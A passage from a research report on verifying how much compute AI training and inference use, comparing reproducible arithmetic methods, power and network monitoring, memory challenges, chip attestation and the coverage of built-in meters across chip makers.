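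*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adds that nothing guarantees the errors will stay within the extra digits. The method also needs more precise arithmetic than the finished model uses, but developers save time and money by training in 16 bits or fewer. Srivastava and colleagues left training on several chips at once to future work.

### Fixing the order of operations

If every chip adds the same numbers in the same order and rounds each sum by the same rule, no records are needed. Arun and colleagues' RepOps library does this. In a matrix multiplication, it adds the products for each entry of the result one by one in a fixed order, though a GPU can still calculate different entries in parallel.

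Their verification scheme gives the same job to two companies. If the results differ, a referee compares hashes of the companies' checkpoints to find the first step where they diverged, then compares hashes within that step to find the first operation where they diverged. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The scheme gives the right answer if at least one company is honest.

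RepOps slowed the training of a 1-billion-parameter model by 67% on an A100 and 374% on the older T4. The tests used 32-bit numbers on one Nvidia GPU at a time. Arun and colleagues chose 32-bit because chips follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic more consistently in that format than in 16-bit.

Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, has since used it for a complete training run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 H100s for about a month and published its data, code and checkpoints. They designed the run so that anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary x86 or ARM processor and get the same bits. This took more than a fixed order of additions:

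- Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, and others round twice, so RepOps makes them all round twice.
- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so the other chips have to do the same.
- Each chip's random number generator gives different numbers from the same seed, so RepOps calculates every random number directly from the seed and its position.
- The order of the training data must not depend on how many chips share the work.

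The method made training much slower. Ordinary PyTorch trained the same model 5.2 times as fast on 48 chips and 6.8 times as fast on eight, even after the team had switched most of its own arithmetic to 8-bit integers. A 16-bit version was 12 times slower than PyTorch on eight chips. Calculating a hash at every step added six seconds to each step, which lowered the speed on 48 chips by 22%, though the team expects to remove nearly all of that delay by hashing on the GPU.

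OPEN-1B is the only complete pretraining run among these tests, but it is small. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training it on 400 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/2,600 of the EU's threshold. Rhyner and colleagues also note that Donaghy and colleagues report no replay on a different number of chips, though they claim their results are the same for any number.

### Emulating the original chip

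Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves the prover's software unchanged and makes the verifier reproduce its rounding. His program runs on an ordinary processor and imitates an Nvidia GPU, including the order in which the tensor cores and kernels add numbers. Nvidia's chips approximate exponentials and similar functions, so he ran every possible 32-bit input through the hardware and saved the results. The table for one function takes up four gigabytes.

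The emulator imitated the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, and Cankaya also confirmed a full pass through that model. The emulator failed on short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's library sometimes chose a proprietary kernel whose order of additions he did not know. In one operation, 38% of the values differed.

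The prover has to record the chip model, the parameters, the way the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each pass. Recording these does not noticeably slow the chips. If the kernels' results vary with batch size, an exact match also rules out undeclared texts in the batch. Some developers, including DeepSeek for its V4 model, now use kernels that give the same result for any batch size. These make reruns simpler, but a match no longer rules out undeclared texts, so a regulator might prefer kernels whose results vary with batch size.

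Emulation can take little computing for inference because the verifier needs to check only a sample. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 texts a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would occupy about three server processors at ordinary speed. He expects emulation to take at least ten times as much computing, which would mean about 30 processors or more. That sample has a 96% chance of exposing a prover who falsifies one record in a thousand.

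Emulation would be far too slow for large training runs. Cankaya did not emulate training, but under the same assumptions, one server processor would need about two and a half years to emulate a single step of the 30-day run. A verifier could instead check individual operations within a step, as the referee does in Arun and colleagues' scheme, but the prover would have to commit to the intermediate results as well.

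Other researchers have reproduced parts of the same arithmetic. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a CPU can exactly reproduce the results of 16-bit and 8-bit matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia GPU. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* covers eleven Nvidia GPUs, and its sequel adds AMD chips from the MI100 to the MI300X. An emulator for AMD's chips therefore looks feasible, but it would also need AMD's kernels and AMD's versions of functions such as exponentials.

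### Avoiding rounding altogether

In the FP16 example, the two orders gave different totals because 2,049 did not fit into 11 binary digits. With one more digit, both would have reached 2,050. CertiSum, the method of Rhyner and colleagues, relies on the fact that if no partial sum can need more digits than are available, the chip never rounds along the way, and any order on any chip gives the same total.

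This works well for MXFP4 because its numbers are simple. Before scaling, each is zero or one of seven sizes from 0.5 to 6, positive or negative. The products add up without rounding as long as the total fits into the 24 binary digits of precision in a 32-bit floating-point number. In a test on web text, 99.2% of the results met this condition regardless of the order of additions. CertiSum uses quick upper bounds to find results that are certain to be exact and recalculates the rest with slower, exact methods.

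Rhyner and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, using one chip and then four from each maker. All the runs ended with identical parameters. On the AMD chips, they also changed the number of chips and the division of work during training, and the results still matched bit for bit. At the larger input sizes, CertiSum made training steps 12–61% slower than the same 4-bit training without it, but they still took no longer than ordinary 16-bit training. On smaller inputs the slowdown reached 77%, and training on computer code instead of web text made the steps a further 16–22% slower.

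CertiSum is the strongest evidence that chips from different makers can repeat each other's training, since it works on two competing accelerators with tolerable overhead. But the 200 steps took only about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the largest test used four chips. The method should also work for Nvidia's NVFP4 format, but 8-bit numbers would need the slow calculations more often.

| Work | Chips tested | What it checked | Cost to the prover |
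|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Nvidia A40, Titan Xp, RTX 2080 Ti | Training of models up to 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus large records |
| Arun and colleagues | Nvidia T4, RTX 3090, A100 | Training and inference on one GPU, up to 8 billion parameters | 67–374% more time to train a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training on Nvidia H100; replay tools also support Apple, x86 and ARM chips | A full training run with 1.6 billion parameters | 5.2–6.8 times the training time |
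| Karvonen and colleagues | Nvidia A100, H200 | Inference, up to 30 billion parameters | None, or a few bytes per token |
| Cankaya | Nvidia A100, L40, L40S, H100 | Inference with 4 billion parameters | A short record of the setup |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD MI350X, Nvidia GB200 | 200 training steps with 8 billion parameters | 12–61% more time at larger input sizes |

None of these tests included Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend, and none came near the scale of a leading model.

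### What a shared architecture would add

Chips that share an architecture in the usual sense can still produce different results. The V100, A100 and H100 all run CUDA programs, but their tensor cores add numbers differently. Two chips can also comply with the same number format standard and produce different results. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the published standard for the MX formats defines how to store the numbers and what their product should be, but lets each maker decide how to round the sum and in what order to add.

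A verifier would gain more if provers all used the same model of chip. It could then rerun large training steps at full speed on its own accelerators, without an emulator or any change to the prover's arithmetic, and check the batch size too. But it can get most of this benefit today by buying some of each chip that provers use. The market has only a handful of important designs, and a few hundred accelerators of each type would cost little compared with the clusters the verifier was checking. The main difficulty would be chips that the verifier could not buy, perhaps because their maker keeps them for itself or export controls forbid the sale.

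For those chips, published arithmetic rules could provide much of the benefit of a shared architecture. A maker would have to state how many products its matrix unit adds at once, how many digits it keeps, how it rounds, and how the chip approximates functions such as exponentials. It would also have to disclose the order in which its kernels and communication software add numbers. Anyone could then build an emulator without months of reverse engineering, and the maker could still change its circuits in the next generation as long as it published the new rules. For checking inference, an emulator would probably work almost as well as owning the chip.

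Emulation on ordinary processors is too slow for large training runs, so they need something stricter. Chipmakers could agree that certain operations must return the exact sum, rounded once at the end. Any accelerator could then check any other at close to normal speed, even if their circuits and instructions differ. CertiSum shows that software can already do this on two makers' chips for one 4-bit format, and hardware designed for exact sums might reduce the overhead. This agreement would need to cover far less than a common instruction set, and it would help more with re-execution.

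## Can compute be verified from outside the chip?

A verifier who reads a chip's meter or reruns its calculations needs to know a lot about that chip. Another approach is to monitor the chip from outside, using the data it exchanges, the electricity it uses and, if a developer rents it, the bill. The same equipment could then work with many designs, including chips already in data centres, so a standard architecture would matter less. Interpreting the readings would still take some knowledge of the chip.

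| Method | What it records | What it can establish | What varies with the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Number and type of chips rented, and for how long | An upper limit on a customer's compute | Peak rate |
| Power sensors | Electricity use of one chip or a whole site | Roughly how many chips are working, and on what kind of task | Power profile |
| Network taps | Data passing through a cable | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Type of link, and the arithmetic needed to rerun the work |
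| Memory challenges | How quickly a machine returns data it should be holding | Whether it has memory free for undeclared work | Memory size and speed |

### Bills and electricity meters

To bill a customer, a cloud company has to record which chips the customer rented and for how long. Together with the chip's data sheet, these records supply every number in the European Commission's hardware formula except utilisation, so they give an upper limit on the compute used. For example, a customer who rents 3,900 H100s for 30 days cannot reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit numbers, even by running them at full speed. A provider could use this calculation to confirm that most of its customers stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without looking at their programs.

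A customer could get around the limit by splitting a training run between providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies' role in AI regulation, therefore suggests that providers track each customer's maximum computing rate as well as their total compute. Ansari points out that billing records don't cover chips in a developer's own data centres. Google, for example, trains its models on its own TPUs, so its records would be another form of self-reporting.

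A power meter works with any chip, but estimating computation from its reading requires a profile of that chip. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its official rating of 10.2. Its power use also changed with the batch size. The 10,000 H100s in the 30-day training run would fill 1,250 such servers and draw 10.5 megawatts at the measured peak. A verifier who divided that total by the official rating per server would count only about 8,200 chips. Baker and colleagues also list predicting a declared workload's utilisation and power use on a given cluster as a problem that still needs research.

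### Recognising a training run

A power sensor is more useful if software can recognise the type of work from the pattern of the sensor's readings. Ansari overstates a result in reporting that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use, network traffic and chip utilisation. The 95% figure comes from *Governing Through the Cloud*, which attributes it to *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), a study of jobs on a computing cluster at MIT.

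*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that every labelled job in that collection was AI training. The researchers ran the 3,430 jobs on Nvidia V100s and labelled each one with the neural network they had trained. The software only had to identify the network. The 95% therefore measures how well software can tell ten kinds of network apart. It does not measure whether software can tell training from inference or a weather simulation. The researchers were also the users, so the users were fully cooperative.

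In Tang and colleagues' own tests, the best method reached 93% accuracy using one minute of readings, such as temperature, power and memory use, from the middle of each job. With readings from the first minute, it reached only 82%, possibly because loading data looks much the same whatever the network.

More recent studies have tested whether software can recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected readings from 152 workloads, including training, inference and tasks unrelated to AI. Their software averaged 98.2% accuracy across 20 types of evasion, and was tested on each type without having been trained on it. The readings came from the chips through Nvidia's monitoring software, which the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could send the verifier an old recording instead.

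In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this weakness by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use when the chip updated the model's parameters. Power use drops because memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does. Accuracy hardly changed when they cut the sampling rate from 10 million readings a second to about 39,000, so a cheaper sensor might work.

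Both studies found that some ways of disguising training as inference make training much harder to recognise, though the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed it considerably. Even without disguises, software that is 97% accurate would misjudge about 300 chips in a data centre of 10,000 at any moment. More readings would correct random mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a program that always looks like something else. The sensor also does not respond to steady current, so it can be used to recognise training but not to measure how much energy the chip used or how much computing it did.

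Any accelerator has to update a model's parameters during training, so the same brief drop may well appear on other designs, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that a state's computing would be difficult to classify from power readings, but that it would be more feasible if the verifier could see the code for a while and collect correctly labelled examples. A verifier would probably have to repeat that for each type of chip.

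A single meter for a whole site would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the meter's reading as

P(t) = P_main(t) + ΣP_small(t) + ΣP_tune(t)

where P_main is the power of one dominant training run, and the sums cover smaller training runs and fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models. The verifier has to tell this site from one that uses the dominant run's share of the power for inference. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use has a regular rhythm. But the smaller runs have weaker rhythms in the same range, and a detector could mistake one of them for the run it is looking for.

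### Tapping cables and testing memory

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. On optical fibre it can be a splitter, made by fusing two fibres so that some of the light goes to the verifier's equipment. Taps at the edge of a cluster pick up users' requests, the model's replies and any files that enter or leave. This traffic usually travels over ordinary networks, whichever accelerator the cluster uses.

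Taps between the chips would pick up the partial results of training, but the traffic there is much heavier and the links depend on the maker. Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over NVLink, while Google's TPUs have their own grid. Taps that split light wouldn't work on copper cables. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that even some optical links would need new transceivers for single-mode fibre, but that the industry is already moving towards it.

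Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option, which is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a slow connection to everything else. If several groups worked together to train a model with 100 billion parameters, each might have to send about 200 gigabytes of proposed parameter changes at every step. This would take 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Generating text at 10,000 tokens per second would need less than a thousandth of that connection's capacity.

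MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which interconnect limits separated training from inference. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has built a prototype that limits the connections of individual server trays. The right limit would depend on how much computing each group of chips can do, so faster chips would need smaller groups. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, which could make the limits less effective.

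Memory challenges test whether a machine is running undeclared work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper for MIRI, describes a version in which the verifier fills the machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. A machine that reserved some memory for an undeclared model would have to store part of the data elsewhere. Reading from local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds.

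The verifier has to know how much memory the chip has. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and an H100 has 80, so a prover who passed off an H200 as an H100 would have 61 gigabytes left unfilled. Filling the memory also interrupts normal work. Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes to fill the main memory of a few hundred chips and hours to fill their solid-state drives.

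### From capture to audit

Cankaya's working paper combines these methods into a system for rival states such as the United States and China. He assumes that neither side trusts chips made by the other and that the system must fit existing data centres. He wants it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It would work as follows:

1. The verifier puts taps on every connection between a group of accelerators and the outside world. The taps calculate hashes of the traffic without interpreting it.
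2. The hashes leave through a fibre that a splitter divides between the two parties. The prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the taps are sending nothing else.
3. The prover stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. At any later time, the verifier can pick hashes at random. The prover must then supply the data behind them to a sealed audit room in its own data centre.
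5. At least three separate computers, one trusted by each party and one by a third, check the data against the hashes, rerun the job and test whether it followed the rules.
6. If the computers agree, they release a result, which may be no more than a confirmation. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.

The separate computers replace a single chip that both sides would have to trust. Cankaya thinks rival states could not agree on such a chip, because nobody can prove it has no hidden flaw. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without altering its circuit layout, by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. He adds that nuclear arms control experts have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. In his system, both parties need to trust only optical parts, such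 as splitters and one-way links, which they can examine under a microscope. The computers should also come from different suppliers, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

The audit computers can use ordinary accelerators for the heavy computation. A small trusted computer gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, then compares that answer with the accelerator's result. The accelerator would have to do the calculation properly because it couldn't copy the claimed answer.

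The taps work in much the same way for any accelerator, but the audit depends on the chip, because an exact rerun still requires either the same hardware or an emulator. Cankaya's system therefore avoids the need for a trusted chip but not the problem of chips rounding numbers differently. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a more tolerant test, in which the verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts the prover's output. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for the results of hidden work.

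Cankaya's system suits inference better than training. For inference, each monitored group could be a few hundred accelerators, and the taps would mostly need to handle text and files. For training, the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its fast internal links, probably by sampling the light they carry.

He also considers a FLOP total too crude for an agreement between rivals and wants to be able to identify every pass through a model. A verifier could still calculate a total from those records by confirming a sample of the declared jobs, adding up the operations in all the declared jobs, and checking that the chips had little unused capacity.

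### Which parts exist

Nobody has built the whole system. Ordinary network taps are commercial products, and Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, which uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. A tap for two parties that distrust each other is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presents a schematic design and assesses its feasibility. The tap also needs a filter to remove messages hidden in the headers or timing of packets. Researchers at Rice University built such a filter from a programmable switch. Cankaya wants one made with fixed circuits, which are harder to tamper with, but nobody has built that version.

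Amodo is working on a pilot that goes further. It says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is combining network taps with the approximate method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It has also run early experiments on filling memory. But as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish a server's own memory from its neighbour's.

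The closest precedents for the audit room are arms-control systems that analyse measurements of a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed. Cankaya's emulator could help with reruns of inference on some Nvidia GPUs, but he has not optimised it for speed.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the audit room unnecessary. These cryptographic proofs show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, but they are still slow to generate. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, which an A100 can perform in under a second. Current proofs also use whole-number arithmetic and do not reproduce the chip's rounding.

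### Six layers of verification

Cankaya develops part of a broader plan that Baker and colleagues published in 2025. They proposed six largely independent layers:

1. Security features in the chip, which could protect a log of its activity.
2. Network taps, with analysis of the traffic between chips.
3. Sensors for quantities such as power, combined with reruns of declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
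5. Interviews with staff.
6. Intelligence agencies' own work.

Each of the six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to get past all of them. Baker and colleagues argue for moving some of the checks off the chip, mainly because features inside a chip depend on suppliers that one party may not trust, and because a chip with weak security may have to be replaced. External devices can be added to existing chips, and engineers can design them mainly for security.

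Baker and colleagues keep the on-chip layer because it could eventually give the most precise results. Off-chip methods also have drawbacks, since the strongest network taps would require new hardware next to the chip, and the analysis needs separate computing clusters that both parties can secure. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. They think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation.

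Those three layers would also help with hidden data centres, a problem that taps cannot solve. When Cankaya's working paper appeared on a forum as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that its proposal would fail if a government could build data centres the verifier knew nothing about. The objection was accepted in the reply, but treated as outside the paper's scope. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips.

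### A shared security component

Chipmakers could also keep their different processors but give them a common way to report what they are and what software they run. This would require agreement on the root of trust, which holds the chip's keys, or at least on the messages it exchanges with a verifier. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a published standard for the messages. A typical attestation has four steps:

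1. The verifier sends the chip a random number, so that the chip cannot reuse an old answer.
2. The root of trust provides hashes of the chip's firmware and settings.
3. It signs the hashes and the random number with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

A valid answer might show that the chip is a genuine H100 running an approved version of Nvidia's firmware, but it would not show how many operations the chip had performed, how long a training run had used it or at what utilisation.

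With a shared protocol, a verifier could use one program to query chips from every maker. The verifier would still need a separate list of approved hashes for each chip and would have to update the list whenever the firmware changed. It would also have to decide which makers' certificates to trust.

Open designs would help with that decision, because outsiders can look for flaws in them. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for their guarantee processor, the separate processor that monitors an accelerator's traffic. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its design among the problems that still need research.

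Some accelerators already use attestation as part of confidential computing, which isolates a customer's code and data so that even the data centre's owner cannot read them. *Governing Through the Cloud* reported in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 and server processors from AMD and Intel had this feature, and that cloud companies were increasingly offering it. A developer could use it to prove to a regulator that a model had passed a particular test, without handing over the model. But in April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread across several GPUs, which large training runs require. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this support.

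Attestation could indirectly support a FLOP count by showing which firmware produced a signed meter reading, but the meter would still have to suit the chip's matrix unit and number formats. *Governing Through the Cloud* reported that a few groups had started to extend confidential computing to audits of training, including the amount of compute used, but had done less work on training audits than on audits of finished models.

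All of this depends on keeping the private key secret. Someone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place, even from a different location. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against governments. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

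### Setting an interface by law

Governments could require a common interface instead of waiting for chipmakers to agree on one. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, showed that such a rule need not favour any chip design. It covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate, but the threshold applied equally to TPUs and any other accelerator. Ansari considers the order evidence that governments can administer compute reporting, although nobody tested whether a dishonest company could submit a false report undetected.

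The order required companies to report certain information but did not require chips to measure it. American export controls have a similar gap. Ansari found in April 2026 that they provided no technical way to verify where a chip went after sale or who used it. He described plans for an international agreement on secure chips, a chip registry and built-in FLOP limits, all still concepts or in early negotiation.

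Location verification would be one of the easier features to require, because any chip that can sign a message and reply quickly could take the timing test that Ansari describes. It would help enforce export controls, but it would not show the European Commission whether a training run had crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. For that, a law would have to require a signed count of operations in each number format and specify how to treat repeated calculations and padding. Chipmakers could then build the counter to suit their own designs.

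## Would a dominant architecture make verification easier?

One chip architecture could become dominant in two ways. A single maker could supply almost all accelerators, as Nvidia would if its rivals left the market. Or several makers could build chips that run the same compiled programs, as Intel and AMD do with x86.

A dominant architecture could make compute use easier to verify in four ways. Inspectors would have fewer designs to learn, engineers would have one meter to build, laboratories would have one set of reference measurements to take, and governments would have one supplier to persuade. How much each would help depends on the kind of dominance that emerges.

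| Expected saving | If one maker dominates | If several makers share an architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer designs to inspect | Partly, because each generation has new circuits | No, because each maker has its own circuits |
| One meter to build | Mostly, with changes for each generation | Only if the shared architecture defines the meter |
| One set of reference measurements | Only for chips of the same model | No |
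| One supplier to persuade | Yes | No, because every maker has to agree |

### Testing the four savings

Inspectors looking for hidden changes to a chip need a reference design of its circuits, and a shared programming model does not provide one. Even a market with only Nvidia chips would contain several designs. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, by January 2026 the B300 accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than 10%. Data centres still run the H100s they bought earlier, so inspectors would need reference designs for both chips and for the chips released between them.

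A dominant design also would not reduce the number of chips. Harack and colleagues expect millions to tens of millions of AI chips to be in use at once, and they consider it infeasible to inspect them all frequently. They propose that inspectors check a data centre's hardware once, then return at random times, after maintenance, or when the verifier has a specific suspicion. A dominant design would make inspectors cheaper to train, but it would not reduce the number of visits they have to make.

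A shared architecture could include a meter, but x86 shows that makers may leave it out. Intel's manuals define a few counters, such as one for completed instructions, that work the same way across generations of its processors. AMD's x86 processors have their own counters, which software has to handle separately. AI chipmakers with a common instruction set would have to agree on how to count operations in each number format and on a root of trust to sign the count, while a dominant maker could decide both alone.

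Reference measurements include a chip's power profile, the hashes of its approved firmware and how it rounds numbers. They apply to one model of chip, and often to one software version, even if all the chips come from Nvidia. Data sheets are a poor substitute for measuring each chip model. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Epoch AI's estimates, reports that a GB300 has eight times the calculated capacity of an H200 for running AI agents, although its lead in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. When Epoch checked the calculation against a real AI model, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

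The main benefit would be that governments had only one supplier to persuade. The United States could require Nvidia to build in a meter, and the rule would cover most new AI computing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chipmaker could also gain from such features, because governments might restrict fewer sales if they could monitor how buyers used the chips. Nvidia could also stop customers from using its gaming chips for large-scale AI training, which breaches its terms of service. However, a dominant company is well placed to resist such a requirement, because neither customers nor governments can easily switch to another supplier.

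Google, the second-largest supplier, is a harder case because it also owns the most AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. If Google built the meter for its TPUs, it would be designing the device meant to check its own compute use. A verifier would need outside engineers to examine the design and test finished chips.

### How much compute would two meters cover?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide 65% of the world's AI computing power and Google's provide 18%, so meters for both could cover 83%. That is a good reason to start with these two makers. But the stock of chips is so large that even a small share without meters could train a large model.

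In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e). One per cent of 15 million is 150,000. Running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, these chips could perform

150,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

or 15 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Other estimates of the stock are higher. *Hidden AI cost* (Business Today) cites a Stanford report that counted 17.1 million H100e by early 2026, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) gives about 20 million in May. In August, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur et al.) reported that Epoch expected the total to double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. The article calls the units chips, but its starting figure of 20 million matches You's count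 of H100e.

| World stock (H100e) | FLOP that 1% could perform in 30 days | Share needed to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.07% |
| 20 million | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.05% |
| 200 million | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 0.005% |

If there were 20 million chips, a verifier relying on coverage alone would have to account for 99.95% of them to rule out a hidden 30-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 95% would be enough. Two meters that together covered 83% of the chips would therefore be insufficient for either limit, though they would come much closer to enforcing the higher one.

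The 83% is also a best case, because it leaves out makers that Epoch does not track. If these makers hold 10% of the world's computing power, the true coverage is about 75%. A meter designed for only one chip generation would cover even less. Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for 50% of peak computing power in mid-2026, according to the Russian article, but about 73% of the calculated capacity for running AI agents, so coverage also depends on what the verifier wants to measure. Peak computing power is the closer match for a limit on training FLOP.

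Meters built into new chips would also not cover older chips. Suppose every new Nvidia and Google chip had a meter from today, the two companies kept their current shares, owners retired no chips, and a stock of 20 million H100e doubled every nine months. After 27 months, 116 million of the 160 million H100e, or 73%, would have meters. But the unmetered part would have grown from 20 million to 44 million.

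These figures are upper limits on what someone could hide, because the uncovered chips belong to many owners in many places and nobody could combine them all for one secret run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could ignore data centres with very few AI chips, but they warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might train a model together. Harack and colleagues assume for planning purposes that developers will be able to spread training across sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, the verifier will have to account for small data centres too.

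Scher and Thiergart describe a way to cover what the meters miss. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the register by other means. The owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A company with one million H100e has 720 million chip-hours in 30 days, so it would have to account for at least 99% of them to rule out such a run. This method works for any mixture of chips, but chips with reliable meters would be much easier to account for.

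### One flaw in many chips

A hidden flaw in a dominant design could let owners falsify the meter on most of the world's AI chips. Ansari thinks governments are unlikely to attack thousands of chips individually, because opening and altering each one takes too much work. He worries more that a government could insert a back door into a whole production run during design, packaging or manufacture.

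Intel's SGX shows how a widely used security feature can fail. Ansari lists several attacks on it, including Foreshadow. In 2018, the researchers who discovered Foreshadow used it to extract the key that an Intel processor signs its attestations with.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend using a variety of designs, so that an attacker who defeats one can reach only a fraction of all chips. Suppose each design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. If every chip has the same design, the chance that all are exposed is 10%. With four equally common designs, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least a quarter of the chips are exposed rises to 34%.

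Whether four designs are safer than one depends on how much compute a violation needs. A quarter of a stock of 20 million chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 30 days, far more than a prover needs to break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Variety would therefore do little to protect a low limit, because the prover could buy the chips with the weakest meter. It would be much more useful against an attempt to falsify or shut down all the world's meters at once.

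Replacing old chips also limits the damage from a flaw. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, or that buyers upgrade every two. If each generation fixes the known flaws of the last, attackers have to find new ones. Nvidia's frequent hardware changes would therefore help a verifier in this respect, even though they make reference measurements go out of date. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest making important parts of a chip reconfigurable, which could give a standard product some of the protection of varied designs.

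### Who would control the meter?

If Nvidia's attestation keys also signed meter readings, anyone who obtained copies of the keys could sign false readings. A mechanism that also required licences would let its operator switch chips off. According to Ansari, a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, would hold this power, and countries that import chips would resist it. He contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with a state's consent but cannot disable them remotely.

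A meter that only reports would therefore be easier to accept than one that can stop a chip. Ansari cites a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to require all or most of a group of governments to approve licences. This would prevent one country from acting alone, but nobody has worked out the details.

Previous attempts to build government access into hardware give buyers reason to be suspicious. O'Gara and colleagues describe the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to let the government listen to encrypted calls. It was never widely used, partly because people worried about privacy and weaknesses in the technology. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip had back doors.

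A rival government could respond to a compulsory foreign meter by buying or developing other chips. Ansari cites a mathematical model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation. A compulsory meter could have a similar effect, which would reduce the market share that made the dominant architecture useful to verifiers.

### Cross-checks need different hardware

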